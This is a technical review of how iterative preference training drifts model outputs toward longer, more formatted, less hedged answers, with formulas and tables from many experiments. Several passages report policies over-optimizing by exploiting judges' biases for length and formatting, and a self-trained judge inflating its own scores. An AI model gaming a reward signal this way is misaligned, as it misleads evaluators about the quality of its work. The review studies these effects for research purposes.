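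This was a single run on fixed preference pairs, with no rounds. On the dialogue data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of the first pass. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, length and distance from the reference model kept increasing, but the win rate did not. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer answers and then failed to pick up harder aspects of quality.

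They looked for the cause in the implicit reward, the score that a DPO-trained policy assigns to an answer. This score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but on the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. This matters for recipes such as Chen and colleagues', which use the implicit reward to rank the policy's own answers, where its length bias is strong.

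Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. When the policy itself wrote the answer, the expected contribution at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. For answers from other sources, it can be negative. A longer answer from the policy therefore tends to get a higher total even if no part of it is better.

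Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, locate the problem in the loss's gradients, which determine how training changes the model. They compare how strongly the loss responds to the probability of the chosen answer and to that of the rejected one, and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

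An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If every token had a probability of one half, a 200-token answer would be about $10^{30}$ times less likely than a 100-token one. When the chosen answer is longer, it is far less likely than the rejected one, and by this argument training concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, training mostly makes that answer less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the short one more likely. Long chosen answers would therefore affect the policy more than short ones.

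The enormous ratio in this derivation disappears in training, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The loss depends on those parameters through log-probabilities, and it is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the two answers. The only length effect left is that a longer answer contributes more tokens to each update. The experiments support this effect, since answers became 10% to 40% shorter when Liu, Bai and colleagues gave less weight to the extra tokens in the longer answer. They also report that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO, so the effect may be weaker in current models than in the 7- to 13-billion-parameter ones they trained.

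### How DPO picks up traits that merely go along with quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account that covers formatting and tone as well as length. It studies a simplified policy that scores an answer as a weighted sum of features. These include causal features, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious features, which correlate with preferred answers in the training data but do not make an answer better.

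At the start of DPO, when the policy equals the reference, the gradient on each feature's weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, the first update shifts the policy toward longer answers.

Later in the run, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have less effect on the update. But the loss measures that margin relative to the reference, so replacing the reference each round resets the margins to zero. Every round then begins with full pressure toward longer responses, regardless of how much the policy has already learned from earlier rounds.

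Moya and colleagues also work out where training settles while the margins are still small. With one content feature and one spurious feature, such as length, their solution for the weight on length reduces to

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mu_s - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c \Delta_s]\,\mu_c}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c \Delta_s]^2}.$$

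Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ are the differences in content and length between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are their averages. The first term in the numerator comes from the average length gap. The second comes from the association between length and content across pairs, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that cancelling the average difference in style doesn't remove the leakage, so pairs whose average length gap is zero can still teach the policy a length preference.

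The two terms also cancel if the judge's choices depend only on content and the model's features capture content fully. The weight on length is then zero, even though chosen answers are longer on average. Iterative training with a length-biased judge doesn't meet the first condition, because the judge favours length itself.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the weight depends on these averages, not the number of pairs. When Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlation for a small neural network trained on synthetic data, its accuracy stayed at about 25% however many training pairs they added. They also tested language models on invented hotel comparisons. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, but during training, irrelevant details such as lobby size also pointed to it. Accuracy was 92% on similar comparisons, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer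 matched the better hotel, and 64% when they pointed to the worse one.

The hotel experiment had no rounds and did not involve answer length, so it supports the general mechanism but not any particular growth rate. It does suggest that using more prompts per round in iterative training will not average out a judge's bias.

### When the judge changes too

The calculations above assume that the judge stays the same, but when a model grades its own answers, each round of training also changes the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the most detailed measurements of this change.

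In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote answers, graded them, and then acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two gradings of the same answer and picked the more accurate one. The gradings it picked became training data for the next round, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

When the two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second. When the scores were the same, it picked the grading it saw first 47.79% of the time in the first round and 87.75% in the second.

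The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from the original model rose accordingly, from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The answers hadn't changed, so the increase came entirely from the judge. The researchers trained the model as a judge only in the first two rounds and report that the bias toward the first position hindered further improvement in the third.

The model's judging also improved in some respects. When the model picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 55.8% of the time before training and 64.5% after the fourth round. A self-trained judge can evidently become more accurate and more biased at the same time. However, the measured biases concern scores and position, and the researchers did not track whether the judge's preference for long answers also grew. The meta-judge preferred longer gradings, and the researchers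 discarded pairs in which the preferred grading was too long.

In a simplified theory, a preference can compound faster when the judge changes each round than when it stays fixed. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability it already assigns to that answer, with the reference model replaced every round. If the penalty for moving away from the reference has a weight of 1, each ideal round squares the policy's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. After one, two and three rounds, the original probabilities are raised to the powers 2, 4 and 8, respectively, before rescaling. With the original model as a fixed judge, the powers would be 2, 3 and 4.

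Fu and colleagues present this kind of loop as a strength, because the influence of a poor starting model on their error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They assume that all answers have the same length, so their analysis doesn't predict verbosity. But they do show that the model increasingly reinforces its own preferences, and nothing in the loop checks whether those preferences are good.

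### What stops the growth

Growth slows if the judge's preference for length levels off. Suppose its reward peaks at 3,000 characters and falls quadratically on either side. If lengths are normally distributed and the first round again raises the average from 1,092 to 1,552 characters, the next two averages would be 1,833 and 2,023. The increases shrink from 460 characters to 281 and then 190, and the average approaches 3,000 without passing it. A judge that penalizes length, as some newer reward models do, would make answers shorter.

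Old data can also slow the growth in length. Chen and colleagues mix earlier preference pairs into each new round, mainly so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. In those pairs, the preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, so mixing them half and half with new pairs would roughly halve the length gap. As the policy comes to favour length, old pairs in which the shorter answer won also counteract it more strongly, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the reference model is updated each round, however, this extra weight starts again from zero each time.

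Pairs of equally good answers with randomly assigned labels have a similar effect. In *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the push from such a pair is zero when the policy has no preference between the two answers, and grows as its preference gets stronger, up to a maximum.

A token limit ends the growth more abruptly. The 9,853 characters that the gamma distribution gives after three rounds would be roughly 2,500 tokens per answer, so with a limit of 2,048 tokens many answers would be cut off. If the judge marks down unfinished answers, the longest ones start to lose comparisons, and the preference for length reverses near the limit.

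## How much has response length grown in published experiments?

Without a length penalty, average answer length has grown by between 9% and about 300% within three rounds. Nearly all of these measurements come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to estimate how often the evaluated model would win if both answers were equally long.

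### The two fastest series

In Yuan and colleagues' self-grading experiment, average response length grew by 42% in the first round of preference training and by another 64% in the second. The raw win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. In a direct comparison on 256 prompts, the final model beat the previous one on 47.7%, lost on 12.5%, and tied on the rest.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length "may be a factor in relative performance". AlpacaEval introduced its length-controlled win rate only after their paper came out, so there is no estimate of how much length contributed.

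Liu and colleagues saw the steepest growth. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters, and judged answers with a 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B. The first round used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in an existing dataset and raised the average to 2,058 characters. After two more rounds on the model's own answers, the average was about 5,600, roughly four times the starting length. Liu and colleagues say the long answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. In a second version of the experiment, which added a length penalty from the second round on, the average stayed close to 2,000.

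The unpenalized model's raw win rate reached 57.6%, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. (One sentence in the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, which must be the gap between the two rates.) Even the controlled figure is well above the 29.6% that a single round of DPO achieved, so the extra rounds seem to have improved the answers on this benchmark as well as padding them. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the score fell from 22.1% after a single round to 18.1%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10, it fell from 6.50 to 6.41, and the untrained model had scored 6.59.

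### Three losses with the same judge

The best-controlled comparison comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They trained Mistral 7B with three different losses, keeping the prompts, the judge and the pair-selection method the same. The judge was PairRM, a small model (0.4 billion parameters) that compares two answers directly. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts, and the policy generated five answers to each. The answers PairRM ranked highest and lowest formed the training pair.

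Their own method, SPPO, treats training as a game in which the policy tries to beat its previous version. It estimates how often an answer $y$ beats the current policy's other answers and trains towards

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\left(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An answer that wins half the time keeps its probability.

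The difference from the other losses is easiest to see with $a$ and $b$, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. If the judge is certain which answer is better, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a-b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

DPO always rewards a wider gap between the values of the preferred and rejected answers. IPO, or identity preference optimization, targets a gap of 1 but doesn't fix either value. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer's value.

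Average response length started at 1,676 characters. Over three rounds, it rose to 1,723, 2,028 and 2,189 with DPO, to 1,855, 2,019 and 2,163 with SPPO, and to 1,693, 2,660 and 2,760 with IPO. A single-round experiment would have ranked the three methods in the opposite order, with SPPO's answers the longest and IPO's the shortest. IPO's jump in the second round also suggests that a finite target for the gap does not by itself prevent rapid growth. However, Wu and colleagues tuned the settings for each loss separately, choosing those that PairRM rated highest, so the loss may not be the only cause.

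Wu and colleagues describe SPPO's growth as more moderate than DPO's, but the DPO figure they quote, 2,736 characters, comes from a model released by the company Snorkel AI. Their own DPO run ended only 26 characters above SPPO. Both DPO models had the same starting point, judge and prompt collection and went through three rounds of iterative DPO, yet answers grew by 63% in Snorkel's model and 31% in Wu and colleagues'. Implementation details evidently affect length as much as the choice between SPPO and DPO does.

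SPPO's length-controlled win rate rose every round and reached 28.5%, while DPO's peaked at 24.2% in the second round and IPO's fell after the first. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 38.8% while answers barely grew, from 1,899 characters to 1,962, 2,021 and 2,066.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 40.3% after the first round of DPO to 32.3% after the third. It also fell in Liu and colleagues' length-penalized run, from 73.7% to 65.8%, so longer answers are not an obvious explanation for the drop.

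### Nine rounds of SPPO

Only one of these series continues past three rounds (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran four, but with length control). In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) repeated the Mistral experiment with SPPO's default settings and extended it to nine rounds. The table compares their measurements with steady growth of 126 characters per round, the increase in the first round. The simple theory predicts steady growth if lengths are normally distributed and the reference moves every round.

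| Round | Measured length | Steady growth | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,676 | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 1,802 | 1,802 (fitted) | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 1,909 | 1,928 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| 3 | 2,051 | 2,054 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 2,257 | 2,180 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 2,301 | 2,306 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| 6 | 2,435 | 2,432 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 2,471 | 2,558 | 28.3 | 25.5 |
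| 8 | 2,691 | 2,684 | 28.3 | 22.9 |
| 9 | 3,402 | 2,810 | 28.6 | 24.5 |

Length grew at an almost constant rate for eight rounds. The gamma distribution, which fit Yuan and colleagues' figures more closely, would have predicted about 3,800 characters after round 8, over 1,000 more than the actual average. In round 9 the average jumped by 711 characters. This could be the start of faster growth or a problem with that one round, and there is no tenth round to show which.

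The length-controlled win rate peaked in round 3 and the raw one in round 6. Between those rounds, answers grew by 384 characters, the raw rate rose by 1.2 points and the controlled rate fell by 1.1. Differences this small could be chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts, but chance is a less likely explanation for the controlled rate's fall of more than six points by round 8. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the judge. Repeated prompts may also have contributed, since the roughly 60,000 training prompts were split into three parts, one per round, and later rounds presumably reused them.

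In Fu and Xue's experiment with randomly flipped labels, the length-controlled win rate of iterative DPO also peaked early, falling from 28.7% after the second round to 23.4% after the third. Most published series stop at three rounds, about when such a decline would begin to appear.

### Other series from 2025 and 2026

Tang and colleagues also ran three rounds of SPPO on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, and its answers averaged 2,191, 2,372 and 2,471 characters. Unlike SPPO, their proposed method, RSPO, penalizes moving away from the original model. On Llama 3 8B, the version with a reverse KL penalty (the same kind as in the KL-regularized objective) produced longer answers than SPPO, at 2,100, 2,289 and 2,504 characters, and had a higher length-controlled win rate, at 43.7%. On Mistral, answers got longer as the researchers strengthened this penalty. Forward KL, which measures the divergence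 in the opposite direction, made them shorter. An anchor to the original model limits how much the policy's probabilities change overall, but apparently length can still change.

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modifies SPPO because PairRM often rates one answer clearly better than another that means nearly the same thing. It moves the target win rate closer to 50% the more similar the two answers are, and adds a term that keeps the model's internal representations of them apart. Response lengths were 2,039, 2,206 and 2,326 with Mistral, and 2,114, 2,208 and 2,287 with Llama 3.

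Their paper also shows how uncertain comparisons between papers are. Chen, Zhu and colleagues copied Wu and colleagues' SPPO figures for one set of results and tested the released SPPO models themselves for another. In their tests, the Mistral models' answers averaged 2,028, 2,172 and 2,294 characters over the three rounds, which is 131 to 173 more than the published figures. The starting model's average, 1,622, was lower than the published one. On the new figures, 60% of SPPO's growth happened in the first round, whereas the published figures show three similar increases. Different sampling settings might explain these differences. S-SPPO's final Mistral answers are 163 characters longer than SPPO's by the published figures, but only 32 longer by the new ones.

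Published lengths may also be labeled with the wrong unit. *MaPPO* (2025), which changes how iterative DPO weights the rejected answer, reports average AlpacaEval lengths on Qwen2.5 7B of about 3,200 tokens for ordinary iterative DPO and 3,100 for its own method. These figures are probably characters, since 3,200 tokens would be roughly 13,000 characters, more than twice the length in Liu and colleagues' extreme case.

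### The series side by side

All lengths in the table are average character counts. Wu and colleagues list Yuan and colleagues' lengths in the same column as their own character counts, which suggests that those lengths are also in characters. The win rates are from the last round shown, and a dash means no figure was printed.

| Training | Model | Judge | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
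|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, DPO | Llama 2 70B | The model itself | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | 20.4 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, DPO without penalty | OpenChat 3.5 7B | Starling-RM-34B | 1,376 | 2,058 | – | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Snorkel AI, DPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 | – | – | 2,736 | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 | 23.4 | 22.3 |
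| Wu and colleagues, IPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 | 31.0 | 28.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO | Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, SPPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,802 | 1,909 | 2,051 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| Tang and colleagues, SPPO | Gemma 2 2B | PairRM | – | 2,191 | 2,372 | 2,471 | – | 50.5 |
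| Tang and colleagues, RSPO with reverse KL | Llama 3 8B | PairRM | – | 2,100 | 2,289 | 2,504 | – | 43.7 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues, S-SPPO | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,622 | 2,039 | 2,206 | 2,326 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues, S-SPPO | Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 1,975 | 2,114 | 2,208 | 2,287 | 46.5 | 41.0 |

### What could explain fast and slow growth

The choice of judge is an obvious possible explanation, since both of the fastest-growing series used a judge other than PairRM. No two series differ only in the judge, but we can estimate a judge's length bias from the answers it selects from a single model. Wu and colleagues used PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from each of several finished models. If PairRM scored longer answers from the same model higher, this selection should have raised the average length. Instead, the average fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters for the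 untrained Mistral model and from 2,736 to 2,616 for Snorkel's. For the three SPPO models trained from Mistral, it rose by only 11 to 46 characters.

Liu and colleagues did the same with Starling-RM-34B on their length-penalized model. Picking the best of 8 answers raised the average length from 2,045 characters to 2,259, and picking the best of 64 raised it to 2,340. If lengths have a standard deviation of 600 characters, as assumed earlier, the best-of-8 result implies a correlation of about 0.25 between score and length. PairRM's largest increase implies about 0.04. The comparison is rough because the policies and possibly the sampling settings differed, but it suggests that Starling-RM's tendency to score longer answers higher contributed to the fast growth.

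It also makes the PairRM runs harder to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's long answers to a length bias in PairRM, because PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 ranked SPPO higher. But PairRM shows hardly any preference for length among answers from the same model, which is where training pairs come from, though it may well favour a long-winded model over a concise one. Some of the growth probably comes from the training itself, as in Park and colleagues' experiments with DPO.

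A weak penalty for moving away from the reference model may explain the ranking. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ as low as 0.01 in every round, while Yuan and colleagues used 0.1. The optimal policy's shift towards longer answers is ten times as large at 0.01 as at 0.1. The number of answers sampled per prompt does not explain the ranking, because responses grew fastest in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which sampled only two. Yuan and colleagues sampled four, and the PairRM experiments sampled five. With the same judge and spread of lengths, the best and worst of five answers should differ in length about twice as much as two answers do.

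Both fast series also started with the shortest answers, so part of their growth may have been catching up to a length that judges prefer. This can't explain all the growth, because Liu and colleagues' model went far past any normal length. Among the SPPO runs, Llama 3's answers started longer than Mistral's and grew less. But Gemma's answers were the longest after one round and still grew by 280 characters over the next two, nearly as much as Mistral's 308 and well above Llama 3's 104.

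In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for such gaps. They ran iterative DPO on several starting models and concluded that stronger models generally have fewer problems with length, although two versions of Mistral 7B had severe problems. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern neatly either, since its length-controlled win rate was the highest in the table.

They also tested the effect of training on a model's own answers. In a single round of DPO on Mistral 7B with 60,000 pairs, training on other models' answers led to an average response length of 1,664 characters when GPT-4 ranked the answers and 1,623 when PairRM did, so the choice of judge made little difference. Replacing those answers with Mistral's own, again ranked by PairRM, raised the average to 2,198. The switch to the model's own answers accounted for nearly all of the growth in this experiment, though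 Liu and colleagues' first round shows that pairs from other models can also lengthen answers.

Shen, Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the similarity between a model's own answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when Mistral wrote both and 0.64 when other models did. When two answers are more alike, length could have more influence on which one is chosen. The S-SPPO results give some reason to doubt this explanation, because the method weakens the training signal from similar pairs, yet its answers were no shorter than SPPO's.

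The number of pairs per round does not predict growth well. Yuan and colleagues used far fewer pairs per round than the PairRM experiments, most of which saw slower growth. The number of updates differed less, because Yuan and colleagues updated the model after every 16 pairs and Wu and colleagues after every 64. One pass through the data took about 250 and 430 updates in Yuan and colleagues' two rounds, and about 310 in each of Wu and colleagues' rounds. Shen, Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of pairs constant. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better results, up to a point, but iterative training also made answers much longer than a single round did.

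## Do formatting, hedging and tone drift in the same way?

Formatting grows over rounds much as length does, while hedges mostly become rarer. But the evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured bold text, lists, emojis and a few habits of tone as training progressed, but they have mostly compared hedging only before and after training. For vagueness and flattery, they have mainly tested what judges prefer.

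### Bold text and lists over three rounds

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model by adding bold-favouring pairs (0.7% of the data) and list-favouring pairs (1.4%) to its training set. The reward model then favoured the bold version in 83% of test pairs and the list version in 80%. They used it to train a policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text.

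Iterative DPO ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with a new reference model every round. Offline DPO used the same 60,000 prompts in a single round, so both methods needed the same number of scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained a model with PPO. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain each format, along with two measures of quality. The last two rows show models that other projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, trained from the same starting model.

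| Model | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 26.96 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 |

After its first round, the iterative model used about as much formatting as the offline model, although it had trained on only a third of the prompts. Over the second and third rounds, the share of answers with bold text rose from roughly 4% to 27%, and the share with lists rose from roughly 45% to 56%.

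The model also got better at following instructions. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 20.7% in the first round, 28.3% in the second and 33.1% in the third. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because the win rate is corrected for length but not for formatting, and GPT-4, the AlpacaEval judge, gives higher scores to responses with bold text and lists. Some of the increase in formatting may also be due to longer responses.

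Formatting can increase without a deliberate bias. RLHFlow and OpenRLHF used reward models trained on larger collections of ordinary preference data, yet bold text reached 41.5% in one model and lists reached 57.4% in the other. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the official chat version of Llama 3 8B with one round of DPO. Bold text and lists increased even when the reward model was trained on data without formatted answers. That reward model had shown almost no preference for lists in controlled pairs, so it may have rewarded something that often accompanies them, such as length or clear organization.

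PPO produced far more bold text than offline DPO, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign that online methods exploit a judge's bias more efficiently. But PPO's initial penalty for moving away from the reference model was also ten times weaker (0.01 against 0.1), which could also have increased the bold text.

### How a rare format becomes common

Fresh samples matter most for a trait that the policy rarely shows. When 0.37% of answers contain bold text and the policy writes five answers per prompt, at most about 2% of prompts have a bold answer for the reward model to choose, or about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts in offline DPO. After the first round, bold text appeared in 4% of answers, so up to 19% of prompts would include a bold answer, or about 3,900 in a round of 20,000. The real numbers are probably lower because bold text tends to cluster on certain kinds of prompts.

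The moving reference also affects formatting differently from length. An answer either contains bold text or doesn't, so the share of such answers can't exceed 100%. Suppose bold text adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to an answer's reward. If $p_t$ is the share of answers with bold text after $t$ rounds, each ideal round multiplies the odds by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

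With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4. A format that starts in 0.37% of answers would then reach about 3%, 17% and 60% over three rounds. One that starts in 27% of answers would reach 73%, 95% and 99%. The same preference therefore looks like accelerating growth when the format starts out rare, and like a large first-round jump followed by smaller gains when it starts out common.

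In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the first round seems to have multiplied the odds of formatting by more than each later round did. If the first round matched offline DPO exactly, it multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and each later round multiplied them by about 3. For lists, the factors were about 2.2 and 1.2. Extra formatting may stop earning reward because many prompts don't suit a list or bold text.

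### Pairs that differ by one bold section

DPO can push formatting far beyond anything in the training examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with controlled numbers of bold section headers. The model averaged 5.9 headers per answer before training.

| Training | Headers in chosen answer | Headers in rejected answer | Average headers after training |
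|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |

After preference training on chosen answers with three headers and rejected answers with two, the model wrote 27 times as many headers as the chosen answers had, turning nearly every word into a header. But the chosen answers had fewer headers than the model's own answers did before training, and training the model to imitate them directly made it use fewer headers.

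DPO overshoots because it learns from the difference between the two answers. The pairs train the model toward more headers without setting three as the target. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headers, and pairs with equal numbers of headers left the count almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning also overshot when its examples had nine headers, but by much less.

This was a single training run, but it implies that keeping the chosen answers only moderately formatted does not limit how much formatting the policy learns over repeated rounds. If the chosen answers are consistently a little more formatted than the rejected ones, training keeps pushing the policy toward more formatting, and the next round's pairs start from a more heavily formatted policy.

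Ordinary preference data should produce a weaker effect, because Geng and colleagues built every pair to differ in the same direction by the same amount. Most judges would presumably also reject an answer made up almost entirely of headers. In iterative training, those rejections would produce new pairs that discourage adding more headers, whereas a fixed set of pairs provides no such correction.

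### Emojis in a deployed chatbot

Formatting can drift while length stays steady. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a conversational model in production. Their average answer stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens. In relative terms, the share of answers with a list varied by 13.7%, while the share with an emoji varied by 238.5% and rose sharply in versions 11 and 12.

The developers noticed the increase in their formatting statistics and also saw user engagement fall. They changed the annotator instructions and the training data mix, and emoji use returned to a more moderate level over versions 13 to 15. *CharacterFlywheel* calls the process self-correcting, but the correction depended on people who were already counting emojis, because response length showed nothing unusual.

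### Hedges tend to disappear

"Hedging" can refer to several habits. An epistemic hedge, such as "I think it's Nouakchott", signals doubt about a claim. A safety caveat, such as advice to see a doctor, warns the reader without necessarily expressing doubt. A vague answer avoids specifics but can still sound certain. Judges treat these habits differently, so they need separate measurements.

Most of the evidence suggests that epistemic hedges decline. *Relying on the Unreliable*, an early study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), used a reward model to score different ways of starting an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged a reward of 4.03, phrases of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged phrasing means that the plain one wins 99.7% of comparisons.

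The preferences in the reward model's training data were much milder. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and phrases of certainty in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. The annotators therefore did not particularly prefer emphatic confidence, and the main pressure was towards plain statements. Measuring overconfidence by counting phrases such as "I'm certain" would miss most of this shift.

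Plain statements still sound confident to readers. In a small experiment with 25 participants, people chose to rely on a plain answer nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on one that claimed certainty. When the answer started with a hedge, about 90% of people chose to look it up instead.

That study used the 2023 DeBERTa reward model, which Fein and colleagues later tested alongside four newer ones. All five favoured confident wording. Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and low confidence when it can't. The correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35, so these models provide only a weak incentive to hedge at the right moments.

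Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 with versions trained on human feedback. When prompted to express their confidence, the base models used more hedges than phrases of certainty, and the trained models did the opposite. When nine deployed models were not prompted to express confidence or doubt, only 5% of their answers contained either.

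Preference training may not be the only cause. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) searched four supervised fine-tuning datasets and found that phrases of certainty outnumbered hedges in three of them, though many expressions were ambiguous. They also found that the setting given in a prompt strongly affects how a model expresses doubt. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, most models almost always expressed some level of confidence, while in a neutral setting they often gave no indication of confidence. A study of hedging across training rounds would therefore need to use the same prompts in each round.

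A model that hedges less may still have useful information about its own uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that training on human feedback made models' token probabilities a less reliable guide to correctness but made their stated numerical confidence more reliable.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured confidence by token probability at successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. By one of its criteria, confident errors rose from about 0.3% in the base model to 2.8% after DPO and 3.8% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. These figures don't measure hedging, because a model can give a wrong answer high probability and still put "perhaps" in front of it.

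These comparisons cover whole stages of training, so they can't show whether hedges decline steadily over rounds. The decline may be uneven, because most hedges could disappear in the first round if a judge penalizes them as strongly as the DeBERTa model does. Length penalties may also reduce hedging, since one such penalty in online training raised expressed confidence.

### Safety caveats and vagueness

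Medical disclaimers have become much rarer across generations of models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models with 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of language-model answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. These are different models from different years, and some developers may have removed disclaimers on purpose, so the decline isn't direct evidence of drift in preference training.

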